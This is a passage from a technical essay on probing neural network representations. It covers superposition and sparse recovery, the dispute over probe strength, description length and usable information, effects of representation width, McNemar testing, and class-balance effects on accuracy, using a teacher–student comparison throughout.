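The other active features act as noise for the linear probe, but they aren't random. A decoder given all 1,000 directions could search for a small set of features whose directions add up to h. Two different sets of eight features differ in at most 16, so they produce the same h only if some combination of 16 or fewer directions cancels exactly. This almost never happens with random directions in 128 dimensions.

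Checking every set is hopeless, because there are about 2 × 10¹⁹ of them. Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, replaces this search with an easier problem. Among all feature values that would produce h, the decoder picks those with the smallest sum of absolute values. When k of m features are active and the directions are random, this usually finds the right answer if the width is at least about

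2k ln(m/k) = 2 × 8 × ln(1,000/8) ≈ 77

So 128 dimensions should be enough for a sparse decoder to recover all eight features, even though the linear probes produce 23 false alarms.

Other versions of the estimate give similar numbers. *Simple Bounds for Recovering Low-complexity Models* (2011) cites a bound for finite problems that adds 5k/4 to the formula, which gives 87. It also proves a simpler bound of about 2k ln m, or 111. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) derives a requirement on the order of 2k ln(m/2k), which would be about 66, though the derivation doesn't determine the constant. The factor of 2 matches the sharp boundary between success and failure that *Message Passing Algorithms for Compressed Sensing* (2009) describes for very large problems with few measurements per feature.

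These figures rest on assumptions that a trained network may not meet. The directions must be random or behave as if they were. Exact recovery also requires h to contain only the active features. If there is a limited amount of noise, *The Convex Geometry of Linear Inverse Problems* (2010) guarantees only approximate recovery. The estimate also applies only to typical combinations of features. According to *Average Case Recovery Analysis of Tomographic Compressive Sensing* (2012), a guarantee for every combination reduces the number of active features allowed at a given width by a factor of about e (2.7). Multiplying 77 by this factor gives roughly 210, so 128 dimensions would not be enough for that guarantee.

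Superposition can also erase information. Shi and colleagues place three features in a plane with their directions 120 degrees apart. If all three are equally active, they cancel and h is zero, as it is when none are active, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart.

The hardest assumption to meet is that the decoder knows the directions. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) calls this unrealistic, since researchers have to learn the directions from activations. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tested how much this assumption matters on artificial data. With the true directions, an iterative decoder recovered the features almost perfectly at every scale they tried, even in new combinations. They then used directions learned by a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a few active units from a large dictionary. Many of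 these directions were badly wrong, and the iterative decoder could not compensate for the errors.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also estimate that with a million features, 100 of them active, a sparse decoder needs about 920 dimensions and a linear one about 20,000. A typical large model's width of 4,096 is between the two. These estimates leave out constant factors, and the formula above would give about 1,840 instead of 920. The linear estimate is for a single linear map that must work on every combination of active features, so it doesn't imply that a probe for one feature would have low average accuracy at a width of 4,096.

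It is less clear whether the network itself could use such densely packed features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) notes that a single layer, with one linear step and one nonlinearity, is much weaker than compressed sensing algorithms. But a transformer has many layers, and Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement iterative sparse decoding.

### The dispute over probe strength

Pimentel and colleagues argue for using the strongest probe available, which may find features that a linear probe misses. A probe's cross-entropy gives a lower bound on the information a representation holds about a feature. The bound is too low by exactly the extra cross-entropy that the probe's own errors add, so the probe with the lowest cross-entropy always gives the tightest estimate. For example, suppose a feature for French has 1 bit of entropy. If a linear probe has a cross-entropy of 0.4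 bits and a probe with hidden layers has 0.1, switching to the second probe raises the bound from 0.6 bits to 0.9.

On this view, it makes no sense to worry that a strong probe "learned the task itself" instead of reading the representation, because the probe can use only information in the representation. If it can predict a feature on fresh data, the representation must contain information about that feature.

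By their argument, if every sentence has its own representation, the representation holds exactly as much information about a label as the input does. A perfect probe would then give the same result for a teacher, a student and an untrained network, so it could not be used to compare them. Pimentel and colleagues accept this, and say that we would learn about language from perfect probes, not about representations.

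Their own experiments show that real probes are far from perfect. They compared the language model BERT with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context, and kept the best of 50 trained probes for each estimate. BERT's representations determine which word is present, and therefore its fastText vector, so in principle they contain at least as much information about parts of speech. But in six of eleven languages, the probes extracted less information from BERT than from fastText. In Turkish, the remaining uncertainty about the part of speech was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. The probes had too little data to extract everything BERT encodes, so even the best of 50 strong probes can show a drop where theory rules out any loss of information.

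Defenders of simple probes care how easily a feature can be read. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, whom Belinkov quotes, warned that a more complex classifier may infer features that the network doesn't use. A linear probe is at least somewhat related to the network's own computation, since each unit of the next layer also starts with a weighted sum. Pimentel and colleagues grant that ease of extraction matters, but object that nobody had defined it properly and that counting a probe's layers isn't a definition, since a single hidden layer with enough units can represent almost any function.

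Neither a linear nor a nonlinear probe is a natural standard for what a network "has". A linear probe can miss a feature that the rest of the network can use, because the rest of the network is nonlinear and can compute an exclusive-or with two units, just as a nonlinear probe can. A linear probe can also succeed when the network has learned nothing. In a simulation in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026), a linear probe recovered two hidden quantities almost perfectly from an untrained network about 100 units wide. To compare a teacher with a student, we need to measure how easily the feature can be read from each, instead of relying on one probe.

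### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how easily labels can be predicted from representations by counting the bits needed to send the labels to a receiver who already has the representations. The easier the labels are to predict, the shorter the message can be. The message must also contain enough information for the receiver to obtain a probe, because the receiver doesn't start with a trained one.

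Their online code covers this cost without sending any of the probe's weights:

1. The sender and the receiver agree on a kind of probe, its starting weights and a training procedure.
2. They divide the examples into blocks, each usually about as large as all earlier blocks together.
3. The sender transmits the first block of labels without compression, which takes log₂ K bits per label if there are K classes.
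4. Both train the same probe on all the labels sent so far.
5. The sender uses this probe to compress the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits.
6. They repeat the last two steps until the receiver has every label.

The description length is the total number of bits. Suppose we send French labels for 3,200 texts using the representations of two networks, A and B:

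| Labels already sent | Labels in the next block | Bits per label, A | Bits per label, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 400 | 400 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 800 | 800 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 1,600 | 1,600 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| **Total bits** | | **362** | **540** |

By the last block both probes predict equally well, so an ordinary comparison would show no difference. But B's probe needed more examples to reach that level, so its labels take 178 more bits to encode.

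Voita and Titov also tried a variational code, which sends the probe's weights explicitly, uses fewer bits for weights that don't need to be precise, and removes unnecessary units. On ELMo's first layer, it cut the second hidden layer of a part-of-speech probe from 1,000 units to 35, but kept 260 when the probe was trained on the control task's random labels. The two codes gave very similar results in most cases.

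Description length separates cases that accuracy barely distinguishes. An untrained version of ELMo's first layer was 2.1 points less accurate than the trained one on parts of speech (95.7% against 97.8%), but its online code was 53% longer. Between ELMo's first and second layers, accuracy differed by 0.2 points, and the ranking changed with the random seed. The first layer had the shorter description length with every seed Voita and Titov tried, and the second layer's online code was 20% longer. Zhou and Srikumar report larger variation in accuracy, as much as 8% between training runs of one classifier.

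Selectivity ranked these two layers the other way round, and description length doesn't settle which ranking is right, because it measures how easily a probe learns the labels, even if the probe does so by memorising words. The random labels also had a shorter code on the first layer (515 kilobits against 717 on the other), so some of that layer's advantage may again come from memorised words.

### Usable information

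The definition of usable information by Xu and colleagues depends on a limited set of allowed predictors, which they call V. For French, V might be all linear probes. Let H_V(Y | X) be the lowest average cross-entropy that any predictor in V can achieve for the label Y when it sees the representation X, and H_V(Y | ∅) the lowest it can achieve without seeing anything. The usable information is the difference:

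I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

V must include predictors that ignore X, so usable information is never negative. In the exclusive-or example, the best predictor that ignores the representation and the best linear probe both have a loss of one bit, so the linearly usable information is 1 − 1 = 0. If V also includes probes with two hidden units, the loss falls to zero and the usable information is 1 bit. If V includes every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information, which Pimentel and colleagues want to estimate. We can therefore see the two sides of the dispute as choosing different sets V.

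A restricted set also makes the quantity easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove that, for sets of limited complexity, the estimation error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of examples. Richer sets need more data because they overfit more, as happened with the Turkish probes.

We define usable information by the best predictor in V, assuming we can find it, while description length depends on how many examples we need to find it. Networks A and B in the table might have equal linearly usable information, since their probes end up equally good, but their description lengths differ by 178 bits.

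*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) extends the idea to comparisons between representations. Its conditional version measures how much usable information about a label one representation adds to what another already provides. For a teacher and a student, this would be how much better a probe could identify French from both layers than from the student's layer alone.

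### Comparing a linear probe with a stronger one

Suppose a linear probe scores 99% on a teacher network and 70% on its student. We then train a probe with hidden layers on each network. If this second probe scores 99% on both, the student has kept the information but encodes it in a form that is harder to read linearly. We would still have to rule out that the second probe reached 99% by memorising, for example by measuring its selectivity.

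If the stronger probe also falls to 70%, erasure becomes more plausible, but the result shows only that neither kind of probe could extract the feature from the examples it had. An extreme case is a feature that depends on whether the number of positive coordinates, out of 20, is even or odd. The rule is simple, but the coordinates have about a million combinations of signs, so a general-purpose probe trained on 3,200 texts would probably do no better than guessing. If the student's score keeps rising with more training data and larger probes, the earlier drop was at least partly a failure to extract the feature.

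The stronger probe's accuracy may also fall by less than the linear probe's, say to 90%. Then at least 20 of the 29 points the linear probe lost came from a change in form, and only the remaining nine could reflect missing information.

Superposition can lower the accuracy of both a linear probe and a probe with hidden layers even when the feature is fully recoverable. In the example with 1,000 features, a linear probe at width 128 loses about two points to interference. A probe with hidden layers could in principle avoid this loss, but it would have to learn the directions of the other 999 features from labels for only one. If it can't, both probes will be about two points less accurate than at width 1,024, although a sparse decoder with the right directions would still find the feature.

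## Does the width of a representation change probe accuracy by itself?

A linear probe fits 1,025 parameters on Sarkar and Deka's teacher and 129 on their narrowest student. This difference alone can raise or lower the probe's accuracy, even when both networks encode the feature equally well. More coordinates let a flat boundary separate the texts under more possible labellings, which helps accuracy. But the probe also has to estimate more weights from the same number of texts, and errors in those weights reduce accuracy.

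### How many labellings can a linear probe fit?

Four points in a plane, with no three on a line, can be labelled French or not French in 2⁴ = 16 ways. A straight line can separate the two classes in 14 of them. If the points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions are the exclusive-or labelling and its reverse. With six points, a line can separate the classes in half of the labellings, 32 of 64.

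Cover's counting theorem gives the general rule. Suppose N points in d dimensions are in general position, which means that no flat boundary passes through more than d of them. The number of labellings that a linear probe with an offset can fit is

L(N, d) = 2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds one point at a time. Take a labelling of the first N points that some boundary fits. If such a boundary can pass through the new point, we can nudge it to either side, so the new point can have either label. If not, only one label is possible. Forcing the boundary through a given point removes one dimension of freedom, so the new point can have either label in L(N, d−1) cases, and

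L(N+1, d) = L(N, d) + L(N, d−1)

When N = 2(d+1), the sum contains exactly half of the binomial coefficients C(N−1, i), so the probe can fit half of all labellings. This is 258 points for a width of 128 and 2,050 points for a width of 1,024. *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964) describes this as a capacity of two random patterns per adjustable weight, counting the offset as a weight. The fraction of labellings the probe can fit falls sharply around this point. At width 128, a probe can fit nearly every labelling of 200 points but fewer than 1% of the labellings of 300.

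With 1,000 training texts, a probe on the teacher could therefore fit any labels, even random ones, while a probe on the student could fit almost none of the possible labellings. Perfect training accuracy on the teacher would not be evidence that it represents the feature. Width can also raise test accuracy in tasks where memorising words helps, such as part-of-speech tagging, because a wider probe can memorise more words.

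The same freedom also makes more new texts ambiguous. Cover calls a new point ambiguous if some boundaries that fit the training data would put it on the French side and others would not. If we pick a labelling of 3,200 texts at random from those that a linear probe can fit, Cover's formula gives a new text about a 4% chance of being ambiguous at width 128 and about a 47% chance at width 1,024.

Real labels aren't random, and 37steps' *curse of dimensionality* argues that theories treating all labellings as equally probable are almost useless in pattern recognition. A feature such as French is far easier to fit than a typical labelling, so the theorem can't predict a probe's accuracy on it. The theorem does show how much capacity a probe has to fit labels unrelated to the network.

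### Untrained networks at growing width

Width can also raise accuracy on fresh data without any memorising. In the earlier simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues, the two hidden quantities are numbers drawn at random between −1 and 1. A fixed random step turns them into 256 cosine waves, and an untrained network of width h turns the waves into a representation. The probe, a linear regression fitted to 8,000 examples, then estimates the two numbers from that representation. Its R² on 2,000 fresh examples, the share of the numbers' variance that it explains, rises smoothly with width and is close to 1 by about 100 units.

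Each unit of an untrained network computes a random function of the input. If a quantity is smooth enough, we can write it as a weighted average over all the random functions a unit might compute. A network of width d contains a random sample of d of these functions, and the squared error from averaging over the sample instead of all of them shrinks at least as fast as 1/d. The width needed for a given error grows in proportion to the number of quantities we want to recover.

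Kutluozen and colleagues found a similar trend in DINOv3, a family of image networks. They drew scenes with four people and two animals, and used linear regression to predict the 12 coordinates of their positions:

| Width | R², untrained network | R², pretrained network |
|---|---|---|
| 384 | 0.45 | 0.86 |
| 768 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| 1,024 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

The score is 0.29 lower for the narrowest untrained network than for the widest, although neither has learned anything it could lose. The widest network is also deeper than the other two, which have the same depth. Among pretrained networks, the drop from widest to narrowest is only 0.05. Each network therefore needs an untrained baseline of its own width.

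Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, found that widening sentence representations with random weights can raise probe accuracy. They started from pretrained word vectors with 300 coordinates, multiplied each by a random matrix to get 4,096 coordinates, and pooled the results over the sentence. Compared with pooling the original vectors, this raised a classifier's accuracy from 81.5% to 88.8% at identifying question types, and from 87.5% to 97.1% at identifying which of 1,000 words a sentence contained. They also tried widths from 512 to 24,576 with three kinds of random encoder. Scores mostly rose with width, though the wider encoders seemed to overfit on a few tasks. InferSent, a trained encoder of width 4,096, beat the best random encoder of the same width by only 1.7 points on average over ten tasks. Its lead would have looked much larger against the original 300-coordinate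 vectors.

### Predicting the representation from the feature

A wide untrained network can pass the usual test, so Kutluozen and colleagues also run the regression in reverse. They fit a linear map that predicts every coordinate of the representation from the hidden quantities, then measure the share of the representation's total variance that the map explains.

The two scores can differ. Suppose two hidden numbers occupy two coordinates of a representation of width 128, and the other 126 coordinates have the same variance but are unrelated to the two numbers. A linear probe recovers both numbers exactly, so the forward score is 1. The reverse score is 2/128, or about 0.016, because the other 126 coordinates account for almost all of the variance.

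In the simulation, three networks of width 1,024 had the same forward score but very different reverse scores:

| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Untrained | 1.00 | about 0.2 |

Kutluozen and colleagues trained the first two networks, together with a linear readout, to output the hidden numbers. Reading a number from a direction with little variance takes large weights, which weight decay penalises. Training with weight decay therefore puts the hidden numbers into the directions with the most variance. Without the penalty, the network outputs them just as accurately but keeps more unrelated variance.

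The reverse score also depends on width. If we widened the example above from 128 to 1,024 coordinates in the same way, the score would fall from 0.016 to 0.002, even though the two numbers would be just as readable. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore also divide the score by its highest possible value, which they get from the principal components, the directions along which the representation varies most, in order. No r hidden quantities can account for more variance than the top r components contain.

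A high reverse score doesn't prove that a network learned anything. On 3D Shapes, a set of pictures of one object against a plain background, pretrained and untrained versions of DINOv3 both had a forward score of 0.96, but the reverse score was 0.11 for the pretrained network and 0.67 for the untrained one. In such simple pictures, properties like colour and size account for most of the variation in the pixels, so they also account for most of the variation in a representation that stays close to the input.

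### More weights to estimate from the same texts

When greater width lowers probe accuracy, the cause is error in estimating the boundary. Suppose that the representations of French texts form a Gaussian cloud with a variance of 1 in every direction, and that those of other texts form an identical cloud centred a distance D away. The best boundary lies halfway between the centres and classifies a share Φ(D/2) of texts correctly, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For D = 2 this share is 84.1%, whatever the width.

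A probe has to find this boundary from n training texts, half of them French. The simplest linear probe averages the texts in each class and uses the difference between the two averages as its weights. We can work out its accuracy in four steps:

1. The true difference between the centres has length D.
2. Each average is over n/2 texts, so its error has a variance of 2/n in every coordinate. The difference between the averages has an error variance of 4/n.
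3. Over d coordinates, these errors have a total squared length of about 4d/n. They are nearly at right angles to the true difference, so the squared length of the weights is about D² + 4d/n.
4. The average score of each class is about D²/2 from the threshold, and scores within a class have a standard deviation equal to the length of the weights.

Dividing the distance by the standard deviation gives

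accuracy ≈ Φ( (D/2) / √(1 + 4d/(nD²)) )

With D = 2 and n = 3,200, probe accuracy falls from 83.7% at width d = 128 to 80.8% at d = 1,024, even though the feature is equally strong in both representations.

Raudys first derived a simple formula for this classifier in 1967, according to *Generalization Error of Randomized Linear Zero Empirical Error Classifier* (Dičiūnas and Raudys, 2000). A probe that also estimates how the coordinates vary together has more estimates that can be wrong. *Intrinsic Dimensionality and Small Sample Properties of Classifiers* (Raudys, 1998) gives the correction for Fisher's linear discriminant, a standard method of this kind, which is to multiply the quantity under the square root by 1 + d/(n − d). With this correction, the accuracy in our example becomes 83.2% at width 128 and 76.4% at width 1,024, so the gap grows from about three points to about seven.

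A classifier that fits the training data perfectly can do even worse. Dičiūnas and Raudys studied one that picks a random boundary from those that make no training errors. With D = 2 and 50 examples per class, its error on new data was 19.3% in 10 dimensions and 27.5% in 50 dimensions. The formula above gives errors of about 17.0% and 20.7% for a classifier that uses the difference between class averages.

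As d grows with n fixed, the accuracy in the formula falls towards 50%. *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules* shows that a classifier's accuracy can fall to chance in this way even when the classes are perfectly separable. *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (2009) explains that if only the first s coordinates are useful, adding more adds no signal, but the penalty still grows with the square root of the number of coordinates.

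When the teacher is wider than the student, estimation noise lowers the teacher's probe accuracy more than the student's. In the French experiment, the student's probe scored 98.9% at width 128. If the student's representations had the Gaussian form assumed here, a probe for an equally strong feature would score about 98.7% at width 1,024. The teacher's probe scored 99.4%, so the noise doesn't explain the teacher's lead and may have made it smaller. With a weaker feature or fewer texts, the noise could completely hide a real loss.

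### Nominal and effective width

The formula assumes that the representation varies equally in all directions, but real representations don't. Raudys gives two examples with 100 variables in which the best possible error is 3%. In the first, every pair of variables has a correlation of 0.3, and the classes differ along the direction in which all the variables rise and fall together. The probe based on class averages behaves as if there were only about one dimension, and its error is 3.2% with five examples per class. In the second, the variables have slightly negative correlations, and the classes differ along a direction with very little variance. Errors from the remaining directions outweigh this difference, and the probe does little better than guessing even with 200 examples per class.

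Fisher's discriminant has an error of 5.8% in both cases with 200 examples per class, because its penalty depends on the actual number of variables. How much width lowers accuracy therefore depends on both the kind of probe and the representation. If training concentrates a feature in a few strong directions, probing a wider model may even require fewer labelled examples than probing a narrow one.

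Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*, found two opposing effects of width across 169 image networks. They split a linear probe's error into parts, including its error on its own training images, which mostly reflects how linearly usable the representation is, and the additional error on held-out images. Wider representations were more usable, but probes trained on them generalised worse. Both effects were tied to the effective number of dimensions rather than the length of the vector. These are correlations across networks that differ in many other ways, although the pattern also held among networks that differed only in width.

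They could also change the width without changing the network, by joining the outputs of several of its blocks into a longer vector. Here are the accuracies of linear probes on one network, MUGS, read at two widths:

| Labelled images for the probe | Width 384 | Width 1,536 |
|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet's training set | 77.0% | 77.3% |
| 1% of it | 66.6% | 62.9% |
| Three per class | 57.9% | 49.6% |

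The wider version is slightly more accurate with all the labels but more than eight points less accurate with three labels per class. The network's weights are the same throughout, so none of the accuracy differences in this table come from the network losing something it learned.

### Learning curves

One remedy is to train each probe on increasing numbers of texts and see whether the gap changes. For the Gaussian example with D = 2, the formula gives:

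| Training texts | Width 128 | Width 1,024 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 78.3% | 65.7% | 12.6 |
| 800 | 82.3% | 74.6% | 7.7 |
| 3,200 | 83.7% | 80.8% | 2.9 |
| 12,800 | 84.0% | 83.2% | 0.8 |
| 51,200 | 84.1% | 83.9% | 0.2 |

A gap that keeps closing like this comes at least partly from estimation. If we don't have 51,200 labelled texts, we can extrapolate from smaller samples. Let z be the number for which Φ(z) equals the accuracy. Under the formula, plotting 1/z² against 1/n gives a straight line. At width 1,024, 1/z² is 2.28 for 800 texts and 1.32 for 3,200. The line through these points reaches 1.00 at 1/n = 0, which corresponds to the correct limiting accuracy of 84.1%.

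Real curves may not follow this formula, so the extrapolated value depends on the shape we assume. Curves can also cross. Dubois and colleagues compared two networks called SwAV and MSN. With all the labels, SwAV scored 76% and MSN scored 74%, but with three images per class, SwAV scored 37% and MSN scored 63%. Measuring at a single training size would have missed this reversal. A wide network also gets an advantage from having many random functions, and that advantage remains even with unlimited labels.

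### Tuning the penalty at each width

A penalty on large weights reduces the effect of estimation errors, but the best strength differs between representations. Kutluozen and colleagues first used the same penalty for every network. The untrained DINOv3 of width 768 scored 0.33 and the pretrained one 0.88. When they chose the penalty separately for each network by cross-validation (repeatedly holding out part of the training data), the scores rose to 0.66 and 0.91. The fixed penalty had therefore caused more than half of the original gap. The untrained representations had 14 to 29 times less total variance, so the probe needed larger weights to read them and incurred a larger penalty.

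A teacher and a student can differ in scale in the same way, so the penalty should be tuned separately for each network. The tuning should use held-out training texts, because choosing among many values on the test texts would inflate the score.

Tuning makes the comparison fairer but doesn't remove the effect of width. In *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons*, Aubin, Krzakala and colleagues (2020) studied large problems with a fixed ratio of examples to dimensions. With the best penalty, logistic regression came extremely close to the lowest error any method could achieve from the data. But that lowest error depends on the ratio. With 3,200 texts, there are 25 examples per dimension at width 128 and about three at width 1,024. In the Gaussian example, a heavily penalised logistic probe uses nearly the same weights as the probe based on class averages, so its accuracy also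 stays at about 80.8%.

### Reducing both representations to the same width

We could also reduce the teacher's representation to 128 coordinates, so that both probes have 129 parameters. The usual way is to keep the top 128 principal components, but this discards low-variance directions even when they are useful. Suppose the teacher encodes French along a direction with a variance of 0.02, while 128 other directions have a variance of 1. If the classes differ only along the French direction, a probe on the full representation could reach 84% accuracy, while a probe on the top 128 components would do no better than chance.

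Keeping only the top components also damages some networks more than others. In Kutluozen and colleagues' drawn scenes, the top 17 of DINOv3's 768 components contained 90% of the variance that the objects' positions could predict, while untrained copies needed 55 to 59. Keeping 32 would therefore remove more of that variance from the untrained networks than from the trained one, and exaggerate what training had added.

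A random projection replaces the 1,024 coordinates with 128 random weighted sums of them. It doesn't favour directions with high variance, but it mixes the feature with everything else, much as features in superposition interfere with one another. In the Gaussian example, this projection keeps on average one eighth of the squared distance between the centres, so D falls from 2 to about 0.71 and the best possible accuracy falls from 84.1% to 63.8%. The loss is much smaller if the representation varies in only a few dozen directions, because 128 random sums then preserve nearly all of that variation. Results vary from one random projection to the next, so averaging over several is better.

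Neither method can raise the best accuracy a linear probe could reach on the teacher, since any linear probe on the shortened representation is also a linear probe on the full one. If a probe on the shortened teacher is still more accurate than one on the student, the teacher's lead doesn't depend on its probe having more weights to fit. If it is less accurate, we can't tell whether the student's representation is really as good as the teacher's or the shortening discarded the feature.

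Widening the student's representation instead doesn't help, because a linear probe can't compute anything from 1,024 random weighted sums of 128 coordinates that it couldn't compute from the 128 coordinates themselves. Wieting and Kiela projected the trained encoder InferSent from 4,096 to 24,576 dimensions, and most of its scores changed by less than two points. The largest change was a drop from 88.5 to 79.5 on a task that rates how closely two sentences are related. They recommend comparing encoders that have the same width to begin with, using the same classifier and settings.

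### Is the difference larger than chance?

Before explaining a drop in accuracy, we should check that it would recur with other test texts. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, use McNemar's test, which compares two probes on the same test items. Items that both probes get right, or both get wrong, tell us nothing about which is better, so the test uses only the disagreements. If b is the number of items that only the first probe gets right and c the number that only the second gets right, the test statistic is

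χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

If the probes are equally accurate, this exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. (Zhu and colleagues write the formula with proportions, in which case the result has to be multiplied by the number of test items.)

In the French experiment, the teacher's probe got about 5 of 800 texts wrong and the student's got about 9 wrong. If the two probes had no errors in common, then b = 9, c = 5 and χ² = 16/14 = 1.1, far below the threshold of 3.84. If the student's errors included all of the teacher's, then b = 4, c = 0 and χ² = 4, which is just above the threshold, but the approximation is poor with so few disagreements. The exact probability that four disagreements would all favour the same probe by chance is 12.5%. The half-point drop could therefore easily be due to the choice of test texts.

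A test can also miss a real difference if there is too little data. Its power is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size, and researchers usually aim for at least 0.8. Zhu and colleagues estimate power by simulation. They train both probes with several random seeds, draw many samples from the test data, run McNemar's test on each sample and count how often the result is significant.

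One experiment compared BERT with GloVe, which gives each word a fixed vector, on predicting whether a sentence is in the past or present tense. A test set of 1,024 sentences was too small to distinguish them reliably, but 4,096 were enough. Smaller differences need larger test sets. For example, 1,024 sentences were enough to distinguish GloVe's vectors from copies with added noise of variance 0.1, but up to 16,384 were needed when the variance was 0.03.

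Sarkar and Deka had 800 test texts. For French, we estimate that detecting a difference between true accuracies of 99.4% and 98.9% with a power of 0.8 takes about 1,600 texts if the student's errors include all of the teacher's, and about 5,500 if the errors never overlap.

Zhu and colleagues compared a logistic probe with a small nonlinear one at detecting swapped words, and 16,384 test sentences were not enough to tell them apart. They call such a comparison "collapsed", meaning that the two set-ups are effectively the same and more data won't separate them. But a real difference too small for the test to detect would give the same result, so it is safer to report the smallest difference the experiment could have detected.

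McNemar's test treats the two fitted probes as fixed, but another sample of training texts would produce different weights, especially at large widths. The probes should therefore also be refitted on several training samples. A significant result also doesn't identify the cause of a difference. BERT's representations have 768 coordinates and GloVe's have 300, so even a reliable gap in probe accuracy between them could come partly from width.

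## How does the balance of classes change the score?

Suppose a probe flags 80% of French texts and wrongly flags 10% of other texts. Its recall (true-positive rate) is then 80% and its false-positive rate is 10%. If a share π of the test texts are French, then

accuracy = 0.8π + 0.9(1 − π)

Accuracy therefore changes with π, even if the network and the probe stay exactly the same:

| French texts in the test set | Accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "no" | Precision | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
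|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 85.0% | 50% | 89% | 0.84 | 85% |
| 1 in 10 | 89.0% | 90% | 47% | 0.59 | 85% |
| 1 in 50 | 89.8% | 98% | 14% | 0.24 | 85% |

Suppose 20 of 1,000 texts are French, and the probe correctly classifies 80% of the French texts and 90% of the others. It flags 16 French texts and 98 others, so its precision, the share of flagged texts that are French, is 16/114, or 14%. Its recall, the share of French texts that it flags, is 80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, here 85%.

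*Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (Li, 2024) gives formulas for accuracy, precision and F1 in terms of the two error rates and π, the share of positives. The formula for balanced accuracy doesn't contain π. In simulations with 18 metrics and 156 combinations of data, AUC varied least as π changed.

### A false loss

Two networks tested on the same texts have the same class balance, unless the labels depend on what each network does. Sarkar and Deka used equal numbers of French and other texts for both teacher and student, so balance can't explain the half-point drop they found.

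Suppose a probe predicts whether a model's answer to a question is wrong. The teacher gets one question in ten wrong and the student gets half of them wrong. The probe is 93% accurate on the teacher and 80% accurate on the student, a fall of 13 points. Always predicting "right" would score 90% on the teacher and 50% on the student. The probe therefore gains 3 of the 10 points possible over that guess on the teacher, or 30%, and 30 of the 50 possible on the student, or 60%.

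The share of the possible gain also depends on the balance, so the student's higher share doesn't mean that its representation is better. In the earlier Gaussian example with D = 2, the best linear probe scores 84.1% when the classes are equally common and 93.0% when one example in ten is positive. Its share of the possible gain is 68% in the first case and 30% in the second. If both networks' representations had this Gaussian form, the teacher's 93% would correspond to 84.1% on a balanced set, and the real difference between the networks would be about four points instead of 13.

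Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, warn that comparing accuracy across samples with different shares of positives is generally not meaningful. They examined a score that predicts which hospital patients will die. A difference in its accuracy between African American and white patients came entirely from the groups' different death rates. At equal death rates, the score did consistently worse for African American patients. (The public sample was too small to generalise from.)

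We can avoid the problem by resampling or reweighting the test sets to the same class balance. This equalizes only the class frequencies, and the teacher and student may still get different kinds of questions wrong.

### How class frequency moves the threshold

The balance of the training set matters too, because it affects where the probe puts its threshold. By Bayes' theorem, the score z of a well-fitted logistic probe is the sum of two terms:

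z = ln(π / (1 − π)) + ln(likelihood ratio)

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the representation is for a French text than for another text. It doesn't depend on how common French texts are. The other term, the log of the prior odds, falls from 0 to ln(1/9), about −2.2, when the share of French texts drops from half to one in ten. Every score should therefore fall by about 2.2. We can instead keep the scores and raise the threshold from 0 to 2.2. A probe trained on balanced data should then label a text French only if the probability it gives for French is above 0.9, instead of 0.5.

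*Horses or Zebras?* (2025) explains that a change in class frequency alters only the intercept of a well-specified logistic regression (the offset b in our probe). The weights stay the same, so the probe ranks the texts in the same order. AUC depends only on that order, so it doesn't change.

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, measured how much accuracy is lost by keeping the same threshold when the balance of classes changes. They trained a small neural network on 500 artificial examples of each class, then tested it on sets with different balances. With 10% positives it scored 90.1%, about the same as always answering "no". Correcting its outputs for the true class frequency raised this to 94.0%. When they instead estimated the frequency from the unlabelled test data, they got 14.7% rather than 10%, but accuracy still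 rose to 93.6%.

Refitting the probe at the new balance moves the threshold automatically, but this can make balanced accuracy misleading. Here is the Gaussian example again, with D = 2 and enough data to find the best boundary:

| Positives | Accuracy with the old threshold | Accuracy after refitting | Balanced accuracy after refitting | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 0.92 |
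| 1 in 10 | 84.1% | 93.0% | 72.1% | 0.92 |
| 1 in 50 | 84.1% | 98.2% | 58.5% | 0.92 |

When positives are rare, the refitted probe predicts the negative class much more often. When one example in fifty is positive, it detects only 17% of the positives. Balanced accuracy falls by more than 25 points, even though the representation has not changed. Changing the balance of the test set leaves balanced accuracy unaffected only if the threshold stays fixed. Giving the two classes equal total weight in training returns the threshold to where it was.

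### What each metric hides

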